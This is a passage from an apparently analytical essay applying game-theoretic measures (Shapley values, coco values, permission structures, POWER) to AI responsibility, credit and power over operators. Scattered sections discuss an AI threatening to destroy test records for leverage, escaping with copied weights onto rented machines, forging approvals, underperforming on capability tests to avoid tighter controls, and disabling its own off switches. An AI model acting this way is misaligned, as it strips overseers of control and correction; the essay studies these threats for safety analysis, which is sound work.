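X is the operator's action and Y is the system's classification of the situation. H(X) is the entropy of the action, meaning its uncertainty before we know Y, and H(X|Y) is the uncertainty that remains once we know Y. Responsibility ranges from 0 for an operator who always follows the system to 1 for an operator whose actions are independent of it.

Entropy doesn't rise in proportion to the number of disagreements. Suppose a system recommends each of two actions half the time, and the operator goes against one recommendation in ten, regardless of which action it recommends. The operator's responsibility is 0.47, although she follows nine recommendations in ten.

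Douer and colleagues applied the model to a cheese factory in Israel. When a sensor indicates that a milk tank is empty, an operator in the control room presses a button to flush the tank with detergent. Each of the 30 tanks empties 4.8 times a day on average. About once a month, a faulty sensor in one of them reports that a tank is empty when it still contains milk, so 99.975% of the alerts are correct. Operators estimated that they could guess the state of a tank correctly 90% of the time.

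Flushing a tank that still has milk in it costs 5,040 shekels on average, and walking over to check an empty tank costs 750 in lost production. An operator who suspects a false alert should still flush the tank, because even then there is a 99.8% chance that it is empty. The expected cost is about 748 shekels for checking and about 11 for flushing. Her guesses would have to be right about 99.8% of the time to make acting on her doubts worthwhile. The best policy is always to follow the alert, so the operator's causal responsibility is zero.

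Douer and colleagues described a case in which an operator followed a false alert and ruined 2,000 litres of milk, and the staff they interviewed disagreed about how responsible the operator was. The control-room operator thought the operator in the case bore little responsibility. The shift supervisor held the operator fully responsible, and the quality manager, the finance chief and a production worker gave similar ratings. Each role had only one respondent, so Douer and colleagues treat the answers as anecdotal.

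The managers had a better argument than the zero implies. In the case described, the supervisor had filled the tank half an hour earlier, and a tank normally lasts four hours. A call to the supervisor would have revealed this. But following every alert without thinking costs only about 1.3 shekels per alert, and there are about 144 alerts a day, so calling about all of them would waste time. The operator's mistake, if any, was failing to notice that this tank was unusual, and the 90% figure averages over such cases.

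ResQu also measures how much the operator influences the action, not how useful that influence is. An operator who ignored the alerts and tossed a coin would have a responsibility of 1, even though her choices would be no better than chance. An operator with a responsibility of zero may still be needed. The tank is cleaned only if someone presses the button, so she could stop production by refusing to press it, even if she never adds any information.

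### Dividing blame

Dividing a loss raises further problems, because people may change their behaviour to avoid being assigned a share. Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2021), in *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, compared several methods on tasks where agents make a series of decisions. They defined the loss as the best result the agents could have achieved together minus the actual result. They then calculated how much of that loss each coalition could have recovered if its members had acted as well as possible and everyone else had behaved as before.

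In the first task, one agent steers through a grid where some squares carry penalties and others are dangerous, and a second agent can override it but incurs a penalty for doing so. The second agent plans with a model of the first one's mistakes, and the researchers varied the accuracy of that model. The pair does best when the model is correct, so a method that rewards good performance should blame the second agent least at that point, but the Shapley value did not.

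In a hypothetical example of this, an AI can either check its operators' work or leave it alone, and checking slows down good work.

| | Careless operators | Careful operators |
|---|---|---|
| The AI does not check | 70 | 100 |
| The AI checks | 80 | 85 |

Suppose the operators are careless and the AI doesn't check. The result is 70, a loss of 30. The AI could have recovered 10 of this by checking. If the operators had become careful first, checking would have recovered nothing. The AI's Shapley blame is the average of 10 and 0, which is 5.

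If the AI does check, the result rises to 80, the best it can achieve with careless operators. But if the operators became careful first, the result would be 85, and the AI could then add 15 by no longer checking. Its blame is the average of 0 and 15, or 7.5. Checking improves the outcome by 10 but increases the AI's blame, because it is the right policy with careless operators and not with careful ones.

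Triantafyllou and colleagues prove that no method can meet four requirements in every case: assign the whole loss, treat equivalent agents equally, spare agents who make no difference, and never increase an agent's blame for improving the result. They propose a method called average participation, which drops the first requirement. For each coalition, it splits the recoverable loss equally among the members who make a difference to at least one coalition, and then averages over all coalitions. In the checking example, the AI's blame falls from 8.3 to 3.3 when it starts to check. But the method leaves 6.7 of the original loss of 30 unassigned before the AI checks, and 11.7 of the remaining 20 after. An insurer who has to recover the full loss could not use this method, though someone training an AI might.

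The second task has four agents who each choose between two levels at every step. They succeed if at least m choose the lower level, but all four always choose the upper one, so any m of them could have made the group succeed by switching. The definitions give the following totals, as a percentage of the loss.

| Agents needed (m) | Shapley value | Banzhaf index | Each agent's own correction | Average participation |
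|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 50 | 400 | 100 |
| 2 | 100 | 150 | 0 | 73 |
| 3 | 100 | 150 | 0 | 33 |
| 4 | 100 | 50 | 0 | 7 |

In the fourth column, each agent's blame is the loss it could have recovered by changing its behaviour alone. Every agent therefore bears blame for the full loss if a change by any one of them would have recovered it, and no agent bears any if two had to change.

The Banzhaf index, the plain average over coalitions, can also assign more total blame than there is loss. If two of the four agents must change to avert the loss, an agent makes the difference when exactly one of the other three has already changed. This is true of three of the eight coalitions the others can form, so each agent gets three eighths of the loss and all four together get one and a half times the loss. The Shapley value avoids this because exactly one agent is the second to change in any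 order of arrival. This kind of over-blaming can happen only with at least three parties.

All of these calculations require knowing how each agent behaves. When Triantafyllou and colleagues used an estimate of that behavior instead, the Shapley value typically over-blamed an agent, and the error grew with the uncertainty. Assigning each agent the lowest blame compatible with the evidence avoids over-blaming, but it leaves more of the loss unassigned as the evidence gets worse.

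### When prevention might fail

*Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (Mu and Najib, 2026) extends Shapley blame to agents whose attempts to prevent harm might fail. In its example, two self-driving vehicles approach a junction in snow and neither brakes, so they crash. Braking would have had a 20% chance of failing to stop the first vehicle and a 60% chance of failing to stop the second.

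A coalition's worth is the probability of a crash when its members act as they actually did and everyone else does their best to prevent it. That probability is 1 with both vehicles in the coalition, 0.6 with only the first, 0.2 with only the second, and 0.12 with neither. The Shapley value gives the first vehicle 0.64 of the responsibility and the second 0.24. The remaining 0.12 belongs to nobody, because the vehicles might have crashed even if both had braked.

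*Who is Responsible?* (Niu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses nearly the opposite assumption in a method for investigating road accidents. Members of the coalition switch to the safest available action, and everyone else repeats what they did. For a single decision like the one at the junction, this produces the same shares. The probability of a crash would have fallen by 0.8 if only the first vehicle had braked, by 0.4 if only the second had, and by 0.88 if both had. Averaging over the two orders again gives 0.64 and 0.24.

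The vehicle with better brakes gets more of the blame because it could have done more to prevent the crash. Similarly, suppose an AI could have avoided an error 95% of the time, and a human supervisor who paid attention would have caught it 30% of the time. If neither made the effort, the AI's share is 0.81 and the supervisor's is 0.16. This seems fairer than splitting the blame equally, at least if someone else decided how hard the errors would be to catch.

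### Would a human have made the same error?

Qi, Schölkopf and Jin (2024), in *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration*, object to Shapley blame because it can fall most heavily on whoever contributes most to a task. They also think we should judge an AI by what a responsible system ought to know and do, not only by what it caused. Their alternative first compares introducing an AI with leaving the task to humans alone. Introducing the AI is blameworthy to the extent that it makes a bad outcome more likely, but the blame is reduced if the AI saves money or time.

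Under one method, responsibility for an error depends on whether humans alone would also have made it. If not, the error is classed as avoidable, and the AI and whoever designed the rule for passing difficult cases to a human are responsible. If humans would have made it too, the error is classed as inevitable. The human is then responsible if the AI passed the case on, and the AI and the designer are responsible if it did not.

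Qi and colleagues tried this on chest X-rays, using a weak image-recognition model as the AI and a stronger one in place of the doctor. The weak model passed on cases in which it was uncertain. The stronger model alone scored 0.896 on a standard accuracy scale, and the two together scored 0.831. The pair made 73 avoidable errors and 85 inevitable ones, which would have happened whether or not the weak model passed the case on. It had passed on only 2 of those 85. Under the researchers' rules, the AI and the designer are therefore responsible for 156 of the 158 errors, including 83 inevitable ones.

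Blaming the AI for those 83 errors makes sense as a way to encourage it to ask for help, but not as an estimate of the harm it did. The 73 avoidable errors are closer to that estimate and resemble a replacement counterfactual applied case by case. A full replacement counterfactual would also subtract any errors that the stronger model would have made and the combined system avoided. No doctor took part, so the result is also little evidence of how real doctors would have handled the cases.

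The choice of comparison is a bigger problem in Qi and colleagues' other test, in which GPT-4 replaced one of two people grading school essays. Agreement with the correct grades was 0.478 on a scale where 1 is perfect, so they set the blame at 0.522. This compares the system with perfect grading, but their own definition requires a comparison with human graders, who also disagree about essays.

### Leading research and speeding it up

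An AI's share of the work can differ from its share of the improvement. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. Humans supervise this work, and Anthropic used its own models to rate who led what. In another of its 2026 measures, the company found no sustained twofold acceleration of its research that it could attribute to AI.

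Both can be true, even for the same months. Suppose Claude instantly finishes the 26% of the research it leads, and people do the other 74% as fast as before. The research then takes 74% as long, which makes it about 1.35 times as fast. To double the speed, people would also have to do their part about 1.5 times as fast. In practice, Claude's part takes some time, and people have to supervise it.

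The 26% may also include experiments that nobody would have run without Claude. These would raise the share of work that Claude leads even if they contributed little to progress. And if the company hired more people or bought more computing power at the same time, part of any acceleration would be due to that.

We can use the speed of research as the worth in a two-party division. If Anthropic's staff work at speed 1 without Claude and Claude does nothing without them, a joint speed of 1.35 gives Claude a credit of about 0.18, or 13% of the total. A joint speed of 2 would give it 25%, which is close to the 26% of research that Claude leads only by coincidence. An AI that led none of the research could get the same 25% by carrying out people's instructions fast enough to double their speed.

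## What the AI could do if its operators refused

Dividing the speed of Anthropic's research between Claude and the company's staff required assuming that Claude does nothing without the staff. That is true if the staff switch it off, but it may not be if they go home for a week and leave everything running. "The AI without its operators" can mean that the operators are absent, that they withhold the computing power, access and permission it needs, or that they actively oppose it.

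Suppose the AI in the solar-cell example could also run an automated design service on the operators' machines. If everyone left and the machines kept running, the service would earn 15 before something broke. If the operators shut down the machines and closed the AI's accounts, the AI would have only a small server rented from an outsider and would earn 6. If they also persuaded the outsider to cut it off, it would earn nothing. The AI's credit is half of its standalone worth in the relevant case plus half of the 40 it adds to the operators' output.

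| What the operators do | The AI's standalone worth | The AI's credit |
|---|---|---|
| Leave, with everything still running | 15 | 27.5 |
| Withhold compute, access and permission | 6 | 23 |
| Actively oppose the AI | 0 | 20 |

Retained power concerns what happens when the operators refuse. An AI that does well unattended has shown only that nobody was in its way.

The operators' 60 is ambiguous too, because it assumes the AI merely stops working. If the AI could also destroy 10 of what they have, perhaps by deleting test records, the operators could count on only 50.

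In *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944), John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern defined worth in terms of opposition. The worth of a coalition is the most that its members can guarantee themselves in total, even if everyone else acts to keep that total down:

$$v(S)=\max_{x_S}\,\min_{x_{-S}}\;\sum_{i\in S}u_i(x_S,x_{-S})$$

Here x_S is the coalition's joint plan, x_{−S} is the plan of everyone outside it, and u_i is player i's average payoff. By this definition the AI alone is worth 0 and the operators alone are worth 50, so the AI's credit is ½(100 − 50) = 25.

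The definition makes most sense when the players compete for a fixed total, because outsiders who reduce the coalition's total then increase their own. In other situations, opposing the coalition may leave them worse off. An AI that had to wreck its own business to destroy 10 of the operators' output would still get 25, although the operators would have good reason to doubt that it would carry out the threat.

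### Threats and what they cost

The coco value, short for cooperative-competitive value, takes the cost of a threat into account. *Cooperation in Two Person Games, Revisited* (Kalai and Kalai, 2011) introduces it with an example of two hot-dog vendors who each choose between an airport with 80 customers and a beach with 200. The first vendor makes $3 per customer and the second makes $1, and they split the customers if they choose the same place. If they don't cooperate, both go to the beach, where they make $300 and $100. They could make $680 together if the second vendor went to the airport, but he would then make only $80 and would want compensation.

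The coco value first gives each vendor $340, half of the largest possible total. It then adjusts for the result of an imaginary contest in which each tries to get as far ahead of the other as possible. Both would go to the beach, and the first vendor would finish $200 ahead. Half of this lead, $100, moves from the second vendor's share to the first's, so their shares are $440 and $240. To carry out the agreement, the first vendor takes the beach, makes $600 and pays the other $160.

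For player 1 the formula is

$$\text{coco}_1=\tfrac12\max(u_1+u_2)+\tfrac12\,\text{val}(u_1-u_2)$$

where val is the lead that player 1 can guarantee in the contest. In the solar-cell example, suppose that the operators initially receive all the money and the AI can do one of three things.

| What the AI does | The AI receives | The operators receive | The AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works | 0 | 100 | −100 |
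| Stops working | 0 | 60 | −60 |
| Stops working and destroys 10 | 0 | 50 | −50 |

The largest total is 100, so each side starts with 50 and the AI's share is 50 plus half its best lead. If the AI can only stop working, its best lead is −60 and its share is 50 − 30 = 20, the same as its credit. If it can also destroy 10, its best lead is −50 and its share is 50 − 25 = 25. The AI then does its work as usual without destroying anything, and the operators give it 25 of the 100, which is 5 more than it would get without the threat.

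More generally, if the AI can destroy d of the operators' payoff by losing c of its own, its share rises by half of d − c, as long as d is greater than c. If it would lose 10 to destroy 10, the threat adds nothing. *Cooperation in Strategic Games Revisited* (Kalai and Kalai, 2011) describes this as the main difference between the coco value and the common method, which works out separately what each player can guarantee and then applies the Shapley value. The common method gives a player as much for a threat that would ruin it as for one that would do it no harm.

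Operators can make threats too. If they could impose a loss of 10 on the AI's developer without losing anything themselves, the AI's best lead would return to −60 and its share to 20. The operators could also reduce the AI's threat by keeping backups. Backups that made the test records impossible to destroy would be worth up to 5 to the operators, who would no longer have to give the AI that amount.

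A threat can affect the coco value even if the player would not want to carry it out. Kalai and Kalai discuss two neighbours who share a lawn that only one of them can water. Watering is worth 1 to her, after subtracting the effort, and 5 to him. The coco value gives each of them 3, so he pays her 2. She would gain by watering the lawn even if he paid nothing, but she could leave her gardener irrevocable instructions to water it only if he pays her 4. Each neighbour can gain by committing first, and the coco value is a compromise between their conflicting commitments.

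Kalai and Kalai concede that it may be unfair for a woman who owns a lawn to charge a man who just likes looking at it. Operators might raise a similar objection to paying an AI that would do its work whether or not anyone paid. They can reasonably ignore its threat to stop unless it can commit in advance to carrying it out.

One axiom behind the coco value is that a player never loses by having an additional option. Without it, a neighbour might gain by breaking her own sprinkler. But it also means that an AI can never lose, and can sometimes gain, by acquiring a new way to do damage. Diffractor (2022), in *Unifying Bargaining Notions (2/2)*, explores the coco value as a bargaining rule but objects to automatically adopting a rule that rewards players for inventing nastier threats. This objection is convincing if the aim is to decide what an AI deserves, but matters less if the aim is to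 estimate what it could extract. Kohlberg and Neyman study values of this second kind, which include the bribes a player might obtain through explicit or implicit threats.

Often neither side knows how strong a threat is. Kalai and Kalai imagine two wrestlers who can either fight for a $1,000 prize or put on a choreographed show, which earns them an extra $500. They agree to put on the show but can't agree on who would win a real fight, so they wrestle privately beforehand, with $1,250 going to the winner and $250 to the loser. Similarly, operators could use a sealed copy of their systems to test what an AI can destroy. However, an AI that expected the test to lead to tighter controls would have a reason to do badly on it.

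The coco value applies only to two parties who are risk-neutral and can make binding agreements and pay each other. It therefore can't be used with a rival like B, or with an AI that can't be held to its promises.

### When the AI needs permission

Instead of threatening an AI, operators can require it to ask before it acts. Gilles, Owen and van den Brink (1991), in *Games with Permission Structures*, analyse groups in which some players can veto what others do. They start with the worth that each coalition would have if nobody needed permission, and a separate list of who needs permission from whom. A player counts as productive in a coalition only if it also contains everyone whose permission that player needs, including superiors further up the chain. The members who meet this condition are the coalition's sovereign part, σ(S), and the new worth is

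$$w(S)=v(\sigma(S))$$

Take the AI that could earn 15 unattended, and suppose that it now needs its operators' permission for everything. When the AI is alone, the operators are missing, so the sovereign part is empty and the AI's worth drops to 0. The operators need nobody's permission and are still worth 60, and both parties together are still worth 100. The AI's credit therefore changes from

$$\tfrac12\cdot15+\tfrac12(100-60)=27.5\qquad\text{to}\qquad\tfrac12\cdot0+\tfrac12(100-60)=20$$

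The operators' credit rises from 72.5 to 80, although they produce no more than before. They gain half of the 15 because the AI can no longer earn it without them. If the AI needed permission from both a developer and a deployer, each of the three would get 5 of that 15. If permission from either company were enough, the AI would keep 10, because neither company alone could stop it.

Gilles and colleagues illustrate the value of a veto with a seller who values an object at $10 and two buyers who value it at $20 and $30. The Shapley value gives the seller $21.67, the first buyer $1.67 and the second buyer $6.67. If the first buyer instead owns the object and the seller only has the right to use it, the seller needs the first buyer's permission to sell. The seller and the first buyer then get $13.33 each, and the second buyer gets $3.33.

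In the model, a player without permission can't act. For this to be true of an AI, the operators have to learn what it is about to do in time to stop it, and refusing permission has to deprive it of something it needs that nobody else will supply, such as a password or a machine. The AI also must not be able to forge an approval or get one by misleading the person who gives it. For example, a policy that agents must ask before spending money doesn't prevent them from spending it without permission if they already have the company's card number.

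The operators must also be willing to refuse, and they may not be if stopping one action requires shutting down the whole system and losing 40. If the AI could get around the requirement one time in five, its expected standalone worth would be 3 instead of 0, and its credit would be 21.5.

### Who controls the weights and the machines

A veto often comes from controlling something that other people need. Hart and Moore (1990), in *Property Rights and the Nature of the Firm*, treat ownership of an asset as the ability to exclude others from using it. What a coalition can produce then depends on both its members and the assets they own. Hart and Moore use the Shapley value to divide the result.

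In their example, a chef can learn a special cuisine at a cost of 100. The resulting meals are worth 240 to a tycoon, but only aboard one particular yacht. The yacht's skipper is easy to replace, so he gets a share only if he owns the yacht. If the tycoon owns it, he and the chef split the 240 equally, so the chef gets 120 and learns the cuisine. If the skipper owns it, the chef needs both men's agreement, expects only a third, or 80, and doesn't learn it.

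By the same reasoning, an AI no better than its rivals could be in a strong position if it controlled the only machines that could run any of them. Controlling an AI involves at least two assets, the weights (the file of numbers that training produces and the model needs to run) and the hardware. Suppose an AI with both could earn 15 alone, and the operators' output without it would fall to 50 if it shut them out of their own machines.

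| What the AI controls | The AI alone | The operators alone | The AI's credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 60 | 20 |
| A copy of its weights, with no machines available | 0 | 60 | 20 |
| A copy of its weights, with machines for rent at 3 | 12 | 60 | 26 |
| A copy of its weights and the operators' machines | 15 | 50 | 32.5 |

A copy of the weights is useless without hardware, but it's nearly sufficient if anyone can rent hardware. Whether stolen weights give an AI much independence therefore depends partly on how carefully cloud companies check their customers. (Control here means control in practice. An AI with the administrator's password can exclude people from a machine that it doesn't legally own.)

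Weights also differ from the assets in Hart and Moore's example because two parties can hold copies at the same time. The table assumes that every copy would refuse to work for the operators. If the operators could start a new copy that was willing to work, it could do whatever work the AI that had left was withholding.

*Endogenous Firm Ownership in General Equilibrium* (Gans, 2025) explains why economists usually treat workers differently from machines. Owners can withdraw a machine from use, but they can't own a worker's skills, so they have to persuade the worker to turn up. A chef who loses access to the yacht he works on still has his recipes. An AI's skills are in its weights, which a company can own, copy or delete. So an AI lacks the bargaining power that even an employee with no property has, unless it can refuse to work and the operators can't retrain it.

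Control also affects which systems people build. Hart and Moore show that assets that are useless without each other should have the same owner. Suppose producing the 40 requires an AI's weights, a data centre and a deployer that must first spend 15 to connect the AI to its records. If different companies control the weights and the data centre, the deployer can expect only a third of the 40, or 13.3, which is less than the 15 it would have to spend, so it won't connect the AI. If one company controls both, the deployer can expect 20, so it will.

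This arrangement has a drawback for the deployer. According to Hart and Moore, a firm's owner can dismiss individual workers and keep the rest, but an outside customer can only stop dealing with the whole firm. Likewise, a deployer that owns the weights and machines can shut down one misbehaving agent, but one that reaches the AI through another company's service may have to stop using the service entirely or ask that company to deal with the agent.

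### From one outcome to many goals

Everything so far concerns one outcome, solar cells and the money they bring in. Turner and colleagues' broader measure of power, which they write as POWER in capitals, averages over possible goals, much as AUP does. In the simplified form that Stavrianos, in *Generalizing POWER to multi-agent games*, starts from, an agent has a set of possible actions a, and a probability distribution D describes the goals it might have. Each goal is a reward function R, which scores the results of actions. POWER is the average of the best score that the agent could reach for each goal:

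$$\text{POWER}=\mathbb{E}_{R\sim D}\Bigl[\max_a R(a)\Bigr]$$

The formula leaves out other agents, who may help or get in the way. In a project that Turner supervised, Stavrianos extended it by holding the other players' strategies fixed. A strategy can depend on a player's own goal and can involve chance. If σ is the full list of strategies, player i's POWER is

$$\text{POWER}_i(\sigma)=\mathbb{E}_{R_i}\Bigl[\max_{a_i}\,\mathbb{E}_{\sigma_{-i}}\bigl[R_i(a_i,a_{-i})\bigr]\Bigr]$$

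where the inner average covers everything that the other players might do under their strategies.

Turner first considered the harsher assumption that everyone else would try to minimise a player's success at whatever goal it had. This is closer to von Neumann and Morgenstern's idea of opposition. The choice of assumption can make a large difference. Suppose an AI has escaped onto outside machines and is equally likely to have any of three goals, none of which involves solar cells. The first goal requires an email account, the second a bank account and the third a laboratory that takes online orders. The AI will succeed at its goal unless the operators block the service it needs, and they have time to block only one.

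If the operators do nothing, the AI's POWER is 1. If they block the laboratory regardless of the AI's goal, its POWER is ⅔. If they always knew the goal and blocked the right service, its POWER would be 0. The AI's standalone worth, measured in solar cells, is zero in all three cases.

The harshest assumption credits the operators with knowledge they are unlikely to have. One commenter on the article pointed out that fixing their strategy is also a problem, because the analyst then has to work out what the other players will really do. Someone estimating retained power can avoid part of this problem by stipulating that the operators refuse, and then only has to find out how competently they would refuse. Using the operators' present behaviour would be a mistake, because it includes all the help they give the AI.

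Stavrianos also proves a result about constant-sum games, in which the players' rewards always add up to the same total, c:

$$\sum_i\text{POWER}_i(\sigma)\ge c$$

The two sides are equal exactly when the strategies form a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no player could do better by changing only its own strategy. Suppose an AI and its operators compete for 100 machines, and each player can guard its machines or not. They hold 50 each if both guard or neither does, but if only one guards, it ends up with 70. When neither guards, either player could reach 70 by starting to, so their POWER adds up to 140. When both guard, neither can do better than 50, so the sum is 100.

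The sum can exceed the number of machines because each side's POWER includes the chance to exploit the other's carelessness. When the operators begin to guard, the AI's POWER falls from 70 to 50, although it can still do everything it could before. An AI's power therefore depends partly on how well people defend themselves.

The theorem doesn't apply directly to the solar cell, because the parties in that example produce 40 more by cooperating and are not competing for a fixed total. Stavrianos suspects that when all players want the same thing, the sum of their POWER equals the sum of what each could achieve with everyone's full help, but leaves cases between a shared goal and pure competition to future work. Turner also notes that the definition ignores the advantage of committing first, as when one driver in a game of chicken visibly tears off the steering wheel. The coco value accounts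 for such commitments, but only for one set of payoffs at a time.

The copy of Stavrianos's article on Turner's website now begins with a warning that treating reward functions as an AI's goals is a misconception. Turner argues that rewards shape a system during training and don't necessarily become its goals. POWER can still describe what a position would let an agent do, given various goals, but it is weaker evidence that an AI trained with rewards will try to reach such a position.

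### A measure of human power

Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, look at the relationship from the other side. They measure how much people can achieve with an AI around, and propose that AI systems should try to increase this amount instead of pursuing ordinary goals. For each goal g that a person might have, let V(g) be the probability that the person would achieve it. The person's power, in bits, is

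$$W=\log_2\sum_g V(g)^{\zeta}$$

Someone who can choose freely among k goals and be certain of success has log₂ k bits of power. Heitzig and Potham set ζ above 1 (2 in their experiment) so that reliable options count for more than gambles.

POWER assumes that the agent always finds the best action. In Heitzig and Potham's model, people make mistakes, follow habits and have fixed expectations about one another, so giving them more options can reduce their power if they can no longer find the right one.

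In the calculation, people plan as though the AI will do the worst thing it hasn't committed itself not to do, but their probability of success depends on what the AI will really do. Suppose a person might want tea or coffee, and the AI controls a machine with two unlabelled buttons. It intends to make tea if she presses the left button and coffee if she presses the right, but it hasn't told her. She can only guess, so she gets what she wants half the time, and her power is log₂(¼ + ¼) = −1 bit. If the AI commits itself by labelling the buttons, her power rises to log₂(1 + 1) = 1 bit. The pessimistic assumption is meant to give the AI a reason to make commitments that people can rely on, not to be realistic.

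In all five training runs of a small simulation, the AI learned to fetch a key, unlock a door and step aside so that a person could pass, without knowing where the person wanted to go. This shows that the calculation can produce helpful behaviour in a very simple world, but Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that it doesn't show how the calculation would work with real people.

They also expect some less welcome results. An AI doing research might share all its findings and still gain more power than the people it was helping, because only the AI could understand some of them. This resembles the reader's worry about the AI that learned materials science to design a solar cell. If the AI could disable its own off switches, it would usually leave people a pause button but disable any button that destroyed it, because destroying it would permanently end its help. An AI that considered itself very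 helpful might disable the pause button as well.

Such an AI could leave people with a high score and no way to refuse its help. Their score depends on what the AI will actually do, so it includes all the help they expect to receive. A firm that had let its engineers go could score as highly as one that had kept them, as long as the AI kept helping. Heitzig and Potham suggest making the AI assume a small chance that it will later start acting at random or minimising human power. Keeping the engineers would then increase the firm's score.

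## Whether credit for an outcome is a kind of power

Heitzig and Potham's score measures the power of the people around an AI. A simpler proposal would look at the AI's own credit and penalise the AI for having too much of it. The argument for doing so is short:

- The AI brought about a share of the outcome, equal to its credit.
- Bringing about outcomes is exercising power.
- So an AI with more credit has more power, and anyone who wants to limit its power should penalise its credit.

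The AI probably did not bring about 20 of the 100 in any ordinary sense. Its credit for the same work would be 4 if there were nine indispensable operators instead of one, and the rival system B gets a credit of 4 even though it sits idle. But the argument could rely on the weaker claim that an AI with positive credit helped to bring the outcome about, which is usually true.

The claim about exercising power is harder to fix. A crane driver who lifts ten tonnes of steel exercises a power, but the site manager can end that power by taking back the keys. Similarly, an outcome that an AI achieved with its operators shows what the AI could do with their help. Whether the AI has any power apart from them depends on what kind of power we mean.

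### Power to, power over and a share of the prize

Bales distinguishes two kinds of power in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*. "Power to" is the capacity to take a broad range of actions, and "power over" is the ability to get other people to do things they would not otherwise have done. If an AI gains illegitimate power over people, they lose power by definition, but "power to" can grow without anyone losing it. For example, a researcher who cures cancer may become rich, and the patients can also do more than before.

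Bales uses the distinction between "power to" and "power over" to criticise an argument that AIs will disempower people. The usual reasons for expecting AIs to seek power concern the power to achieve goals, since money and technology help with almost any goal. Only illegitimate power over others automatically comes at their expense, so the argument needs a further step showing that AIs seeking power would disempower people.

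It is easy to make the same mistake about credit, because when the total is fixed, a larger share for one party leaves less for the others. If the AI gets 20 of the 100, the operators can get no more than 80. But the operators had only 60 without the AI, so both parties have gained.

People who study voting have long argued over whether the Shapley value measures power. In 1954 Shapley and the economist Martin Shubik applied the value to committees, treating a group of voters as worth 1 if it could pass a proposal and 0 if it could not. Shapley wrote of such games that "the acquisition of power is the payoff", which comes close to saying that credit is power. Felsenthal and Machover (2003), in *A Priori Voting Power*, answer that the Shapley value at best estimates a voter's share of a prize that the winners divide, which is different from the voter's influence over whether proposals pass.

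Lionel Penrose, a geneticist and psychiatrist, had already proposed a measure of influence in 1946. In its later form, it is the chance that a voter can change the result when everyone else votes at random. The sociologist James Coleman later split this measure into two. The power to prevent action is the chance that a voter could have reversed the result given that the proposal passed, and the power to initiate action is the same chance given that it failed. For a committee of three, these definitions give the following figures.

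| Rule | Each voter's Shapley value | Influence | Power to prevent | Power to initiate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three must agree | 1/3 | 1/4 | 1 | 1/7 |
| Any two are enough | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Felsenthal and Machover compare unanimity with majority rule to show that voters can have the same share of power under both but twice as much influence under majority rule. Coleman's measures separate the power to block a proposal from the power to get one passed. An AI on a three-member committee has a Shapley value of one third under either rule. Under unanimity it can block any proposal but has little power to get one passed, while under majority rule it has less power to block proposals and more power to pass them.

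Influence also doesn't add up the way credit does. Under the 1958 rules of what is now the EU's Council of Ministers, France and Germany each had an influence of 0.3125 and Belgium had 0.1875, for a total of 0.8125. If the three had agreed always to vote together, their bloc's influence would have been 0.75. A rule that always distributes exactly 100 points therefore probably doesn't measure influence.

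In *Voting Power Measurement*, a history of the subject, Felsenthal and Machover (2004) blame much of the confusion on researchers who treated influence as though it were money. They also object that many decisions produce no prize for the winners to keep. If an AI helped persuade a city to build a dam, dividing the dam's profits would not measure the AI's influence on people whose land the dam flooded.

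### Standalone worth and leverage

With one AI and one operator, we can say exactly what credit mixes together. Suppose that the operators' fallback, meaning what they could produce without the AI, already includes any replacement that nobody can withhold from them. What the AI adds to that fallback is then its leverage, and the two-party formula becomes

$$\text{credit}=\tfrac12\,\text{standalone worth}+\tfrac12\,\text{leverage}$$

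Standalone worth is a narrow kind of "power to", since it covers only one sort of outcome. Leverage is a kind of "power over" the operators if the AI can refuse to work. Otherwise, the leverage belongs to whoever can withdraw the AI or switch it off.

The same credit can come from very different amounts of each:

| The AI alone | The operators alone | Together | Leverage | The AI's credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
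| 0 | 60 | 100 | 40 | 20 |
| 10 | 70 | 100 | 30 | 20 |
| 20 | 80 | 100 | 20 | 20 |

The operators in the first row can stop the AI completely if they are willing to lose 40. Those in the last row would lose only 20 by giving up the AI, but it could go on producing 20 without them. The last row is therefore the greater concern for someone worried about the AI escaping control, and the first row for someone worried about its developer raising prices.

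An AI's credit is an upper limit on its standalone worth if the game is superadditive, meaning that separate groups produce at least as much together as they do apart. The AI then adds at least its standalone worth to any coalition it joins. Its credit is an average of these additions, so it can't be lower than its standalone worth. An AI with a credit of 2, for example, could produce no more than 2 by itself. If we could rely on superadditivity, a low credit would be reassuring, but a high one needn't be alarming because the AI might still produce little by itself.

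However, the limit fails when people and an AI work badly together. In the trial by Goh and colleagues, GPT-4 scored 92 alone, but its credit was only 47 because physicians with access to it scored 76.

The limit also applies only to outcomes on a single scale. The table for the solar cell counts what the operators value, so an AI with other goals might have a standalone worth of zero in that table and still get most of what it wants. Converting between scales is not straightforward, because many sets of numbers can represent the same preferences. For example, multiplying all of a machine's utilities by 10 and adding 1,000 would change none of its choices. *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games*, by Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, studies people who delegate decisions to machines whose preferences may differ from theirs. It therefore shifts and rescales both the person's utilities and the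 machine's before comparing them, and the method of rescaling affects which disagreements count most.

One could apply the limit separately to each goal. If the goal were to control as many computers as possible, the table would list how many each coalition could control, and the AI's credit in that table would be an upper limit on how many it could control alone. But an analyst with only the solar-cell table can't fill in the one for computers, and the operators would presumably never have helped with such a goal.

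Sourbut and colleagues also distinguish a machine's capability from how closely its preferences match those of the person it works for. Low credit could result from a lack of either. An AI that adds little to the production of solar cells may be incompetent, or it may be competent but have little interest in solar cells.

### What replacements take away

More replacements reduce an AI's leverage but not what it can do alone. To see how this affects credit, suppose there are m equally good systems, each able to earn w by itself, with w less than 40. The operators need only one. A system that works for them gives up its own w, while the others keep earning theirs.

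Each system can count on w without any cooperation. The only thing left to divide is the extra 40 − w that exists when the operators have at least one system. The earlier formula for m substitutes applies to that remainder, and because the Shapley value is additive we can add the two parts:

$$\phi_{\text{each}}=w+\frac{40-w}{m(m+1)}$$

| Number of systems | Credit of each if w = 0 | Credit of each if w = 10 |
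|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 25 |
| 2 | 6.7 | 15 |
| 3 | 3.3 | 12.5 |
| 9 | 0.44 | 10.3 |
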